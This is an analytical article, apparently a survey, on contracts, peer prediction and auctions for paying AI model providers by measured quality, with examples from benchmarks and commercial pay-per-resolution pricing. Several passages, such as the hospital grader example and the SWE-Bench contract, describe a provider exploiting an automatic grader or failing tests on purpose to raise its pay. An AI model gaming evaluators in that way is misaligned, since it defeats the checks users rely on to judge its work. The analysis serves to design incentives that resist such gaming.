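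In this example, a higher score is always stronger evidence that the provider used the more expensive model. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. When it holds, the cost-robust contract with the lowest maximum payment is a threshold rule, which pays the full amount for every score above some cutoff and nothing below it. The one with the lowest average payment pays only for the top score.

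Without the property, the best contract may pay more for a middling score than for a high one. That can happen if the cheaper model either does very well or fails completely, while the best model is reliably decent. The provider would then have a reason to make some of its answers worse.

### What it cost to be ignorant of costs

In 2024, Saig and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 and its programming counterpart, CodeLlama, which are now several generations old. They used the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and estimated from electricity use that a million tokens cost about $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64, respectively. The contracts had to make the provider choose the largest model.

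A programming answer counted as correct if the code passed its automatic tests. The models passed more often on MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level problems, than on HumanEval, a set of 164. The contract for MBPP still cost more, because the largest model's lead was smaller on that set.

When the user did not know the costs, the payment rose by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. The two figures are so close because of the cost estimates. The largest model's nearest rival, the 13-billion-parameter model, cost about 40 cents less per million tokens. A user who knew only the range of costs had to allow for the possibility that this rival cost as little as the smallest model, which was 46 cents cheaper than the largest, and 46 is 15% more than 40.

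The third benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 prompts for multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Here the researchers first considered only contracts that never pay less for a better score. Not knowing the costs raised the lowest average payment from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens, or 15%. Saig and colleagues report that the lowest maximum payment rose by 1.7%, but the amounts they give, $6.16 and $6.63, differ by 7.6%.

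The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most, and a bonus for the best. Providers may accept this more readily than an all-or-nothing rule.

When the contract could pay less for a better score, the average payment fell from $4.82 to $0.92, but the largest payment rose to $73.40. The $0.92 average and $73.40 maximum imply that the contract paid out on about one answer in 80. The benchmark had only 80 prompts, so one or two unusual answers could have produced that result, and a user shouldn't expect to save that much in practice.

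### When the provider also chooses how long to reason

In the model by Sreenivas and Larson (August 2026), the provider also decides how many tokens to spend on reasoning. The user offers it a linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the value of the work. When quality is the percentage of correct answers, a 30% share is the same as paying 30 cents for each correct answer worth a dollar.

They assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens of reasoning and then levels off:

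accuracy = *M* × (1 − e^(−*k* × tokens))

*M* is the model's accuracy ceiling, and *k* is how fast accuracy approaches it as tokens are added. The provider keeps adding tokens until the next one would cost more than it earns. If *c* is the cost of a token divided by the value of one percentage point of accuracy, the provider uses no tokens unless its share exceeds *τ* = *c* / (*M* × *k*). Above that, it uses (1/*k*) × ln(share / *τ*) tokens. A larger share therefore leads to more reasoning, but each equal increase in the share adds fewer tokens than the one before.

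With two models, there is usually also a switching threshold for the provider's share of the proceeds. Below it, the cheaper model earns the provider more, and above it the stronger one does. Both the model and the number of tokens change abruptly at the threshold. Sometimes, though, the stronger model is better value at every share, so the provider always uses it. In other cases the threshold is above 100%, so the stronger model isn't worth its cost even to someone who keeps all the proceeds.

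If the provider had only one model, the user's best offer would be a share equal to the square root of *τ*. With two models, the user has to compare the best offer that gets the cheaper model with the best offer that gets the stronger one. The offer for the stronger model can't be below the switching threshold.

In one example, Sreenivas and Larson fitted parameters for two small Llama models on competition mathematics and assumed that the 3-billion-parameter model costs four times as much per token as the 1-billion one. If the provider had only the larger model, the user would offer a share of about 23%. A provider with both models prefers the smaller one at that share, and switches to the larger one only at about 37%.

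The user still does better by offering the higher share. At a 37% share, the larger model gets about 70% of the answers right, and the user is left with value equal to 45 points of accuracy after paying the provider. With the smaller model, the user's best offer is a 14% share, which gives 43% accuracy and leaves the user with the equivalent of 37 points.

Reasoning models often spend hundreds of tokens before they can answer anything, and this start-up cost makes the provider less willing to use them. On the same mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model could reach 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for the smaller Llama. But at the costs the researchers assumed, no share of the proceeds would have made the provider use the DeepSeek model.

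Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a provider would find these thresholds without being told the theory by having a learning algorithm play the provider for 2,000 rounds. The algorithm chose among small open-weight models, first on MATH (competition problems) and then on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). In ten of the 14 model pairings, the theory predicted a switch at some share, and the algorithm's switching point was within 16% of the prediction. In the other four, it learned to use one model throughout, as predicted. A second algorithm, playing the user on MATH, settled on shares close to the theoretical optimum.

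This is good evidence that the equations describe what a profit-seeking provider would do, but the test conditions favoured the theory. The researchers chose the stronger model's cost, usually so that a switch would occur, and gave the algorithm inputs that matched the form of the theory. When larger language models played the provider instead, they moved towards the stronger model as the share rose, but they used too few tokens and, in two cases out of three, chose the stronger model too often at low shares.

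Sreenivas and Larson assume that the user knows the provider's costs, while Saig and colleagues assume that the provider can't vary its reasoning continuously. Neither paper gives a formula for a user who doesn't know the costs and whose provider can vary its reasoning continuously.

### The profit that limited liability leaves

At the smallest payment that works, the provider makes the same profit with the best model as with the cheaper one. That profit can be large, because the cheaper model also passes some of the time. Suppose the models in the 80% and 70% example cost 3 cents and 1 cent per answer. At 20 cents per pass, the provider makes an average profit of 13 cents on an answer that costs it 3 cents. On the harder task, where the models are easier to tell apart, its average profit is 1 cent.

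Limited liability prevents the user from recovering this profit through an upfront fee. Sreenivas and Larson show that it also leads to too little reasoning, because the user offers a smaller share to save money and the provider then uses fewer tokens.

For a single model with a *τ* of 0.04, the user's best offer is a 20% share. The user then gets 64% of the value that perfect use of the model's abilities would produce at no cost, and the provider gets 9.6%. Another 9.6% is lost because the provider stops reasoning too soon. The provider's profit exactly equals this loss because of the shape of the accuracy curve, but lowering the share always reduces how much reasoning the user gets.

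A better test reduces the provider's profit, as the hospital's second check did, and so does competition among providers who bid for the work.

### What sellers charge for results

Several companies now charge for AI customer service by results. The user here is the business that buys the service, not the customers who write in. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, by Rike and Buchanan (2026), cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI has also begun to offer outcome-based pricing to some large customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

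HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 2026. The software company Sierra usually charges nothing if a conversation goes unresolved, as Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains. For three other sellers, the published rules show in detail what counts as success:

- The software company Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, this includes any conversation in which Fin gives an answer and the customer asks for nothing more. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.
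- Salesforce began offering pay-per-resolution for its Help Agent in July 2026. The price is $2. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, reports that the conversation must have at least two turns and mustn't end in explicitly negative feedback. The customer also mustn't have asked for a human, unless the final feedback was explicitly positive.
- Zendesk waits 72 hours after the last message and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the agent resolved the request, Zendesk deducts the price from an allowance that the business has bought. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The business negotiates the price with Zendesk.

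These prices are high compared with the likely cost of using a better model. If a better model adds 2 cents per conversation, Fin's $0.99 price covers the extra cost once the model raises the billed resolution rate by just over 2 percentage points. Salesforce's $2 price covers it at 1 point. But providers have other costs besides models. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99, and that it lost money on them at first.

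Salesforce also sells its agents at a flat $2 per conversation, according to its *Agentforce Pricing*. The company says its agent resolves 70% of inquiries on its own help site. At that rate, a business that paid $2 only for each resolved conversation would spend an average of $1.40 per conversation, and the seller would bear the cost of the failures.

Intercom may have less incentive to serve small businesses well than Fin's headline price suggests. Businesses that use Fin with another company's help-desk software pay $49 a month for a plan that includes 50 resolutions, according to Fin. A business pays the same $49 whether Fin resolves five conversations or 50, so improving the service earns Intercom nothing extra that month unless resolutions exceed 50.

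### When the provider works for the grader

All of these rules tie payment to measured success, which can differ from actual success, especially when a customer goes silent. Intercom charges for a conversation if a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and leaves. Salesforce charges after two hours of silence in a text conversation, or ten minutes on a voice call. When Martin asked about customers who close the tab and go to a competitor, a Salesforce executive replied that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next."

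Counting silence from customers as a resolution weakens the provider's incentive to use a good model, even if the provider does nothing to exploit the rule. Suppose a good model resolves 70% of conversations and a cheap one 50%, and half of the customers with unresolved problems leave without complaining. The provider can then bill for 85% of conversations with the good model and 75% with the cheap one. The gap between the models falls from 20 percentage points to 10, so the payment per billed conversation needed to justify the good model doubles.

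The provider can also shrink the gap on purpose. If it made human staff so hard to reach that 90% of dissatisfied customers gave up quietly, it could bill for 97% of conversations with the good model and 95% with the cheap one. It would earn more with either model, but at $0.99 per billed conversation, the good model would bring in an average of only 1.98 cents more per conversation than the cheap one, which would no longer quite cover an extra 2 cents of computing.

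Smaller choices can have the same effect. Intercom charges if Fin gives an answer and the customer disappears, but not if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer disappears, so Intercom can earn more when Fin guesses confidently than when it asks. For sales inquiries, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when it decides otherwise, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from a doubtful case if Fin approves it. These rules create ways for a seller to profit, but they aren't evidence that any seller has tried to exploit them.

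Paying more can overcome random grading errors, but it doesn't stop a provider from exploiting the grader. Suppose the hospital's provider finds a writing style that impresses the automatic grader. Using the cheap model with this style costs $1.10, and the grader accepts 88% of the summaries, although doctors would still accept only half. At $5 per accepted summary, the provider earns $3.30 by exploiting the grader and $1.50 by using the good model.

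To make the good model more profitable, the hospital would have to pay $1.90 / 0.02 = $95. If the grader accepted 92% of the stylish summaries, no payment would work, and every increase would make cheating more attractive. The result that users can offset a noisy evaluator by paying more holds only while the best model scores higher than anything else the provider might do, including tricks nobody thought of when estimating the pass rates.

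Under a threshold rule, a provider earns the whole payment by raising a score from just below the cutoff to just above it, so it has a strong reason to work on the grader's borderline cases. A linear contract pays the same amount for each extra point. It usually costs more for the same incentive, but a provider gains less from finding a small error in the grader.

Who grades the work may matter even more. In the theory, the user evaluates the work, but in these markets the seller usually applies the rules and counts the successes. Zendesk's check of silent conversations is stricter than treating silence as success, but Zendesk runs the model that does the checking. It does let businesses trace each charge to a ticket and see the reason for it, and Salesforce offers full transcripts if a business disputes a bill.

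Transcripts don't show what customers did after the chat ended. A business can learn some of this from its own records by counting how many customers with supposedly resolved problems soon write again, phone or ask for a refund. If payment depends on those results, a provider gains less by persuading customers to end a chat with their problems unsolved.

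## Deciding how much to check, and checking when no one knows the right answer

We have assumed so far that the hospital can tell an acceptable summary from a bad one for free. In practice, an automatic grader is cheap but makes mistakes, and a doctor's time can cost more than the summary. The hospital therefore has to choose between a less accurate check, which raises the payment per accepted summary, and a more accurate one, which costs more to run.

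The hospital can also combine the two checks, using the cheap one to decide when to run the expensive one. The second check lowered the average payment by $1.07 per summary, so if each use costs $1.10, running it on every summary would lose the hospital 3 cents per summary. But a summary that fails the first check earns nothing, so there is no reason to check it again. The good model's summaries pass the first check 90% of the time, which lowers the average cost of the second check to 99 cents per summary and leaves the hospital 8 cents ahead.

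### Adaptive contracts

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study contracts that work this way:

1. The user announces which results of the first check will lead to a second one, and what it will pay for every possible result.
2. The provider chooses a model and does the work.
3. The user sees the result of the first check.
4. If the contract calls for a second check, the user pays for it and sees the result.
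5. The user pays the provider the announced amount.

The user's utility is the value of the answers minus the payments and the cost of the second checks.

Sometimes that cost uses up everything the two sides could have gained. Suppose the provider has a free model whose answers are worthless and a better one that costs $1 per answer and produces answers worth $2. The first check gives the same result for both models. The second costs $1 and always reveals which model the provider used. To get the better model, the user has to spend $1 on the second check and pay the provider $1, so the user gains nothing. Without the second check, the user can't give the provider a reason to use the better model and again gains nothing. If the user could see which model ran, there would be $1 to gain on every answer.

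This can't happen with an ordinary contract, where the user sees the outcome for free. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the paper, that a linear contract then guarantees the user at least the total possible gain divided by the number of actions open to the provider. With two models, the guarantee would be 50 cents.

### Finding the best contract

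Once the user has decided which first results to check further, a standard method called linear programming quickly finds the best payments. Deciding which results to check is harder, because the number of options doubles with each additional possible first result. With a grader that gives ten different grades, the user has 1,024 options.

Saig and colleagues prove that the problem is still manageable in several cases. If the provider has only a few models, some optimal contract runs a second check after no more of the possible first results than there are models. With three models and ten grades, the user has to compare only 176 possibilities. The problem is also manageable if the checks have only a few possible results, or if the two checks are independent, better results are always stronger evidence of a more expensive model, and the user wants the most expensive one. In that last case,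 the best contract pays for just one combination of results.

Without such structure, the problem is NP-hard, and so is getting within any constant factor of the best utility. The proof uses a network of points joined by lines, where each line stands for a way to cheat and each point stands for a first result that the user could check further. Checking a point exposes the cheats on the lines that touch it, so the cheapest contract checks the smallest set of points that touches every line. Finding that set is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

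A buyer who worries only about which of three models ran can ignore this result. But a provider that can also vary its prompts, precision and reasoning length has many more possible actions, so the guarantee for a small number of models may not help much.

### Why random checks have no best rate

A user can save money by checking only some of the time, if it pays more when a check goes well. In the $1 example, the provider uses the better model as long as that earns it an extra $1 on average. The user can achieve this at any rate of checking:

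| Chance of a check | Payment if the check finds the better model | Average payment | Average cost of checks | User's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1 | $1 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 50% | $2 | $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $0.01 | $0.99 |

The user can always do better by checking less often and offering a larger payment. Its utility approaches $1 but never reaches it, so no contract is best. Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the user would otherwise pay for checks.

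Contracts near the bottom of the table are impractical. The provider would work 100 times, on average, for each payment, so even a slight dislike of risk would deter it. The user would also be tempted to cheat. If the draw called for a check, which would cost the user $101 in total, the user could claim that it hadn't.

The paper considers two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. One is that the user commits to the payments but not to a rate of checking, which suits cases where the provider can't verify how often the user checks. The provider will then believe that the user checks occasionally only if the user is indifferent between checking and not checking. So the payment for unchecked work must equal the cost of a check plus the average payment after a check.

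The other restriction is that a check can only lower the payment, as when a customer deducts money from an invoice for faults such as security holes in software. The user can still commit to a rate but can't offer a huge bonus for passing a rare check without paying at least as much for all the unchecked work.

In the $1 example, either restriction puts the user back at zero. In other cases, random checks still save something. In one of the paper's examples, the provider can choose a model that costs 1 or either of two free ones. Each free model matches the costly one on one check and does worse on the other. A second check costs 1, and the user runs it only after a good first result. The paper reports the rates and total costs below, and the payments follow from its figures.

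| | Always check | Checks can only lower pay | No commitment to a rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a second check after a good first result | 100% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Payment if there is no second check | – | 13.33 | 10.53 |
| Payment if the second result is good | 16.67 | 13.33 | 15.88 |
| Average payment to the provider | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Average cost of second checks | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.315 |
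| Total cost to the user | 6.60 | 6.375 | 6.315 |

Random checks reduce the total cost by only 3% to 4% here, because most of that cost is the provider's pay. With either restriction, random checks never cost the user more than fixed ones, but nobody has found a tight limit on how much random checks can save.

### Two tests on benchmark data

The paper's first case study uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts that compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The provider can use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The first check is free and records only whether an answer has at least 250 characters. The second costs 30 cents and has a person compare the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. An answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the user.

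Under the best adaptive contract, the user checks only the short answers. The user pays 47 cents for a short answer that wins, nothing for one that loses, and 3 cents for any long answer. These payments are enough to make the provider use GPT-4o. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so the checks cost about 3 cents per answer on average and the payments about 5 cents. The user pays for long answers to deter the provider from using GPT-3.5, which writes short answers about twice as often.

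With the adaptive contract, the user keeps an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best non-adaptive contract. The non-adaptive contract leaves the user with about 88 cents, roughly what they would get by settling for GPT-4o mini. In 100 random redraws of the prompts, the adaptive contract did strictly better about 90% of the time, mostly by between 1.5% and 21%.

I doubt that this contract would work with a real provider, because the provider can easily control answer length. It could tell GPT-4o to keep every answer short. If short answers still won 46% of the time, the provider would collect about 22 cents per answer instead of 5. The user would have to pay for a check on every answer, and the user's utility would fall to about 40 cents. A first check has to measure something that the provider can't easily change.

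The second case study is based on SWE-Bench, a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects. The provider has six OpenAI models, and the user wants GPT-5, which fixes 65% of the bugs. GPT-5 mini costs about an eighth as much and fixes 59.8%, so it takes many tests to tell the two apart. In the basic version, the user runs two tests and can then run eight more.

When tests are cheap, the best contract calls for eight more tests if the first two both pass. When tests cost more, it calls for the eight if the first two both fail instead, and when tests are very expensive, it never calls for them. Checking after two failures saves money because GPT-5 fails both of the first two tests only 12% of the time, while it passes both 42% of the time.

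But the paper's figures imply that this middle contract pays the provider only if it fails the first two tests and passes the other eight. With GPT-5, that happens about once in 256 attempts. A provider that could fail tests on purpose would therefore fail the first two. The theory rules this out by assuming that the provider chooses only which model to use. A real buyer should require that passing more tests never lowers the payment, even though this raises the average cost.

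The researchers also found that it was best to run three tests at first and 17 more if needed. They assumed that each test costs 125, compared with 140 for running GPT-5. A buyer with cheap automatic tests would need to redo the calculation.

### Comparing providers with each other

All of these contracts need a check that reveals something about quality on a known scale. Users often can't tell what a score means because they don't know how difficult the work was. Suppose a good model scores 80 on an easy batch of documents and 60 on a hard one, while a cheap model scores 60 and 40. A score of 60 could then come from the good model on a hard batch or the cheap model on an easy one. If the user paid only for scores of 80, an honest provider using the good model would earn nothing on hard batches.

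A second provider's score on similar documents helps to resolve this. If the user splits each batch at random between two providers, both face the same difficulty, and the difference between their scores shows whether one used a worse model.

Suppose the good model costs $3 per document and the cheap one $1, as in the hospital's case. The user pays each provider a fixed 50 cents per document and gives the one with the higher score a prize of $5 per document, which they split if they tie. Whatever its rival does, a provider that uses the good model instead of the cheap one raises its prize money by $2.50 and its costs by only $2, so using the good model is a dominant strategy. Both providers then use it, tie, and receive $3 each per document, which exactly covers their costs. In reality, luck also affects each provider's score, so the prize would have to be larger.

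Economists call a scheme that pays by rank a tournament. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that when workers are risk neutral, pay by rank can be as efficient as pay by individual output. They also found that unequal ability causes problems. In our example, a provider with a much better cheap model could win without trying. Handicaps can restore competition, but only if the user knows the providers' abilities in advance.

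Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, studied workers who dislike risk. Each worker's output depends on effort, individual luck and a shock that affects everyone equally. They proved that:

- without a common shock, individual contracts beat tournaments, because a rival's luck only adds noise to a worker's pay;
- if the common shock varies enough, a tournament is better, even with just two workers;
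- with enough workers, a tournament does as well as a contract written by someone who can observe the shock.

They also showed that the best tournament doesn't depend on how the common shock is distributed, so a user can run one without knowing how often hard batches come up.

A tournament uses only the ranking, which discards information. Green and Stokey report that Holmström showed in 1982 that when a common shock adds to or multiplies everyone's output, the best contract needs just two numbers, the worker's own output and the group average. For AI services, I expect relative pay to be most useful when the difficulty of the work varies a lot and the user can't reliably measure it. Relative pay doesn't help if the providers all agree to use cheap models.

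### Using one provider's answer to check another's

Relative pay still requires the user to score the work. Sometimes the user can't, for instance when it asks whether a research proposal is promising and won't find out for ten years. It can still ask more than one provider and compare their answers.

Paying providers whenever they agree with each other doesn't work well. Suppose half of all proposals are strong. A careful review is favourable for 85% of strong proposals and 45% of weak ones, so 65% of reviews are favourable. A provider whose own review is unfavourable will think the proposal is probably weak, but will still expect another careful review to be favourable with 54% probability. If it is paid for agreement, it will therefore report a favourable review.

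Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoids this. The user treats each provider's report as a forecast of what another provider will report, and pays according to how good the forecast was:

| Provider's report | Implied chance that the other report is favourable | Implied chance that it is unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | 71% | 29% |
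| Unfavourable | 54% | 46% |

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other provider's actual report. This is always negative, and closer to zero is better. A provider with an unfavourable review expects the following scores if the other provider is honest:

honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

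The provider therefore earns more by being honest, even though it expects to be contradicted. Miller and colleagues show that the user can multiply all the scores by a constant to cover the cost of careful work, and add another constant to keep payments positive, without making dishonesty attractive.

Paying providers for agreeing with each other can be expensive when careful reviewers often disagree. Suppose a careful review costs $2 more than a careless one. A simple rule that works here pays each provider $17.50 when both report a favourable review, $32.50 when both report an unfavourable one, and nothing when they differ. Paying more for the rarer unfavourable verdict makes honesty worthwhile. The user pays each provider about $13.40 on average for $2 of extra effort, because a provider that never reads the proposal would still match the other often enough to earn $11.40.

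Providers also have to answer without seeing each other's reports. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) shows that when the truth is hidden and the situation is symmetric, a single report carries no information about effort, but agreement between reports does. A provider that copies an earlier report is certain to agree with it, so the user can't learn anything about effort from their agreement.

### When everyone gives the same empty answer

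Under that rule, honest work is a best response if the other provider is honest. But if the other always reports "unfavourable", the best response is to do the same, and both then collect $32.50 per proposal without reading it.

This is called an uninformative equilibrium, and early peer prediction schemes couldn't eliminate it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two people, one task and two possible answers, there is always an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. The payment scheme could thus lead otherwise truthful people to report dishonestly.

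One response, from Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, requires several similar tasks. A provider earns a bonus when its report matches another provider's on the same task, and pays an equal penalty when its report on one task matches the other's on a different task. Neither provider knows in advance which tasks will determine the bonus and which the penalty. If both give the same fixed answer to every task, the bonus and penalty cancel.

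In the proposal example, honest reviewers agree on the same proposal 62.5% of the time and on different proposals 54.5% of the time. They earn 8% of the bonus on average, so a bonus of $25 covers the $2 of effort. A provider that ignores the proposals earns nothing on average, whatever the other provider does. But an honest provider can lose $25 on a single proposal. Limited liability forbids that, so the user has to add a fixed fee or settle over many tasks, where the gains and losses largely cancel out.

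This scheme can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If reviewers give grades from one to five, a reviewer who would give a one knows that another may well give a two, so both can earn more by reporting one whenever they think the grade is one or two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other. The condition that rules out merging grades in this way held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

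Their Correlated Agreement mechanism also rewards pairs of different grades that tend to occur together. Honest reporting then pays at least as much as any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than reporting without doing the work. The mechanism needs only two participants and three tasks, but the user has to know which grades tend to occur together or estimate this from many reports.

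A stronger guarantee is that honesty is a dominant strategy. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) achieves this with a finite number of tasks. As *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains, the idea is to pay each participant for how much her reports reveal about another participant's reports, so someone who gives the same report on every task earns nothing. Both papers assume that each participant uses the same strategy on every task.

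*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts the method to AI providers, which mostly write text rather than choose grades. Another language model estimates how likely one answer is, both with and without seeing a second answer. The second answer scores well if it makes the first more likely.

I think the biggest problem for AI services is that different providers may run the same model. Suppose a user asks yes-or-no questions, with each answer equally common. Two different models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions if their errors are independent. Subtracting the 50% agreement expected by chance leaves each provider with 32% of the bonus. Two providers that run the same cheap model with no randomness make the same mistakes, so they agree almost every time without conspiring and earn nearly 50% of the bonus, even if the model is often wrong.

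Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that participants may coordinate on some signal other than the one the user wants. They mention a proposal to check a random fraction of the reports against the truth. For AI work, a user should probably also choose providers whose models come from different developers, although this is hard to confirm because a provider can substitute one model for another.

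### Learning what to pay

Most of these rules require the user to know something about how often careful providers agree. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mechanism that learns this over repeated tasks.

In one example, two people label pictures as cats or tigers. Each kind is equally common, each person is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort worth 0.1. If each person gains 1 when the labels match and loses 1 when they differ, an honest worker earns 0.54 on average after subtracting the effort. Guessing without looking earns 0 on average, and misreporting the label they saw loses 0.74. The user can reduce both the gain and the loss to 5/32 and still get honest work, paying each person exactly 0.1 on average.

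The lower payment is enough only if workers are as accurate as the user assumed. If they are right only 80% of the time, they earn about 0.056 on average, which doesn't cover their effort, so they have no reason to take part. The payment of 1 still works as long as each worker is right at least about 66% of the time. So a user who doesn't know how accurate its workers are has to overpay at first.

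The mechanism begins with tasks whose answers the user can get from an outside expert, and pays for correct reports. It uses these reports to estimate how often participants agree. It then switches to peer prediction, with payments large enough to make honest reporting worthwhile at every level of agreement that fits the data. It repeats the estimate at intervals that double in length, and the extra payment shrinks as the data accumulate.

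Han and colleagues measure regret as the total paid above the cost of effort. They prove that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks cuts the average overpayment per task by about half. No mechanism that reliably keeps everyone honest can do substantially better in the worst case.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which three workers labelled a million items. The workers were right about 70% of the time and were programmed to report honestly. The researchers then calculated whether any worker could have gained by lying or guessing, and found no such case. However, the mechanism needed expert answers for roughly the first 100,000 items. At the assumed price of 3 each, those answers cost about 300,000, a third of what all the workers' effort cost over the whole million.

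The guarantees assume that skill stays roughly constant, but AI providers update their models often. A user would have to widen its safety margin or buy new expert answers after each major update. The mechanism also assumes that participants care only about their pay for the current task. A provider that planned ahead might misreport early on, accepting a small loss, to distort the estimates that determine its later pay.

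## Choosing among providers by an auction on price and quality

An auction on price alone gives the hospital's work to the provider that plans to spend least on it. To avoid this, the hospital can make providers compete on quality too. Asker and Cantillon (2010) describe the usual format, a scoring auction. The buyer announces a formula for ranking offers, each seller proposes a price and the features of what it will deliver, and the offer with the highest score wins.

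Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, compared three versions of this auction. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers what it offered at the price it offered. In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the score of the best losing offer, so it can charge more than it bid. In a second-preferred-offer auction, the winner has to match that losing offer's exact price and quality.

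Suppose two providers can each write a summary worth $10 to the hospital at a cost of $3. Either could run a second model to check the summary for errors. Checking adds $3 to the summary's value and costs the provider either $1 or $2.50, with equal probability, and only the provider knows which. If the score is the value to the hospital minus the price, both kinds of provider offer checked summaries. A provider that can check for $1 can offer a score of $13 − $4 = $9, and one that can check for $2.50 can offer $7.50. When one of each kind competes in a second-score auction, the provider with the lower cost wins and charges $5.50, which leaves the hospital with $7.50.

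Che found that the buyer does better by committing to a formula that gives quality less credit than it is worth. Suppose the hospital credits checking with only $1.50. A provider whose checking costs $2.50 now offers a plain summary, which scores $7. Its cheaper rival can charge at most $4.50 for a checked summary and still match that score. The table shows what the hospital keeps under each formula.

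| Cost of checking | Chance | Checking credited at $3 | Checking credited at $1.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 for both providers | 25% | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| $1 for one, $2.50 for the other | 50% | $7.50 | $8.50 |
| $2.50 for both | 25% | $7.50 | $7.00 |
| Average | | $7.88 | $8.25 |

The hospital gains by paying efficient providers less, but it sometimes goes without a check that would have been worth having. It also has to stick to the formula it announced. If both providers needed $2.50, the hospital would be tempted to buy the check anyway, and providers who foresaw that would ignore the formula.

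Asker and Cantillon explain that a scoring auction can be the best possible mechanism when a single number sums up what each supplier privately knows about its costs. AI providers may differ in both the cost of a basic answer and the cost of extra reasoning, so a user can't assume that a scoring auction is the best mechanism.

### Why selling computing by the token leads to waste

Artola Velasco and colleagues apply scoring auctions to AI services in *Test-Time Compute Games*. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while answering, such as reasoning for longer or writing several answers and choosing one. The paper first models today's market, in which each provider has a fixed price per token and decides how much compute to use on each kind of task. Using more compute improves the answers and raises the user's bill. It also raises the provider's profit on each query, because every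 token sells for more than it costs to produce.

In the paper's example, two providers charge 25% more than their costs, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user:

| | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider 1, low compute | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high compute | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
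| Provider 2, low compute | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high compute | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

A user who compares value for money chooses Provider 1 whichever mode it runs, because even $0.55 is more than Provider 2 can offer. Provider 1 therefore runs the high mode and makes four times the profit. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user but cost $0.75 to produce, so total surplus falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

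Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when users always choose the best value. The provider that can offer the best value serves everyone, and it uses as much computing as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. Competition limits the waste. If Provider 2 could offer the user $0.60, Provider 1 would have to switch to its low mode to keep the work.

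### The auction, worked to the end

The proposed alternative is a second-score auction, which a third-party platform runs separately for each task:

1. The user gives the platform a small set of typical queries.
2. Each provider chooses a level of computing, estimates the quality of its answers to those queries, and bids that quality together with a price.
3. The platform gives the task to the provider with the highest score, which is quality (in money) minus price.
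4. The user pays the winner according to this rule:

payment = winner's quality − runner-up's score

A provider's dominant strategy is to bid its cost, as in Vickrey's second-price auction, and to choose the level of computing that maximises quality minus cost. If Provider 1 moved from its low mode to its high one, for example, its payment would rise by $0.40 but its cost would rise by $0.75.

The paper doesn't apply the auction to its two-provider example, but the rule determines the outcome. Provider 1 bids its low mode, worth $1.40, at a price of $0.25, for a score of $1.15. Provider 2's best score is $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. Provider 1 wins and is paid $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90.

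| | Per-token market | Auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's gain | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Provider 1's profit | $0.25 | $0.65 |
| Total surplus | $0.80 | $1.15 |

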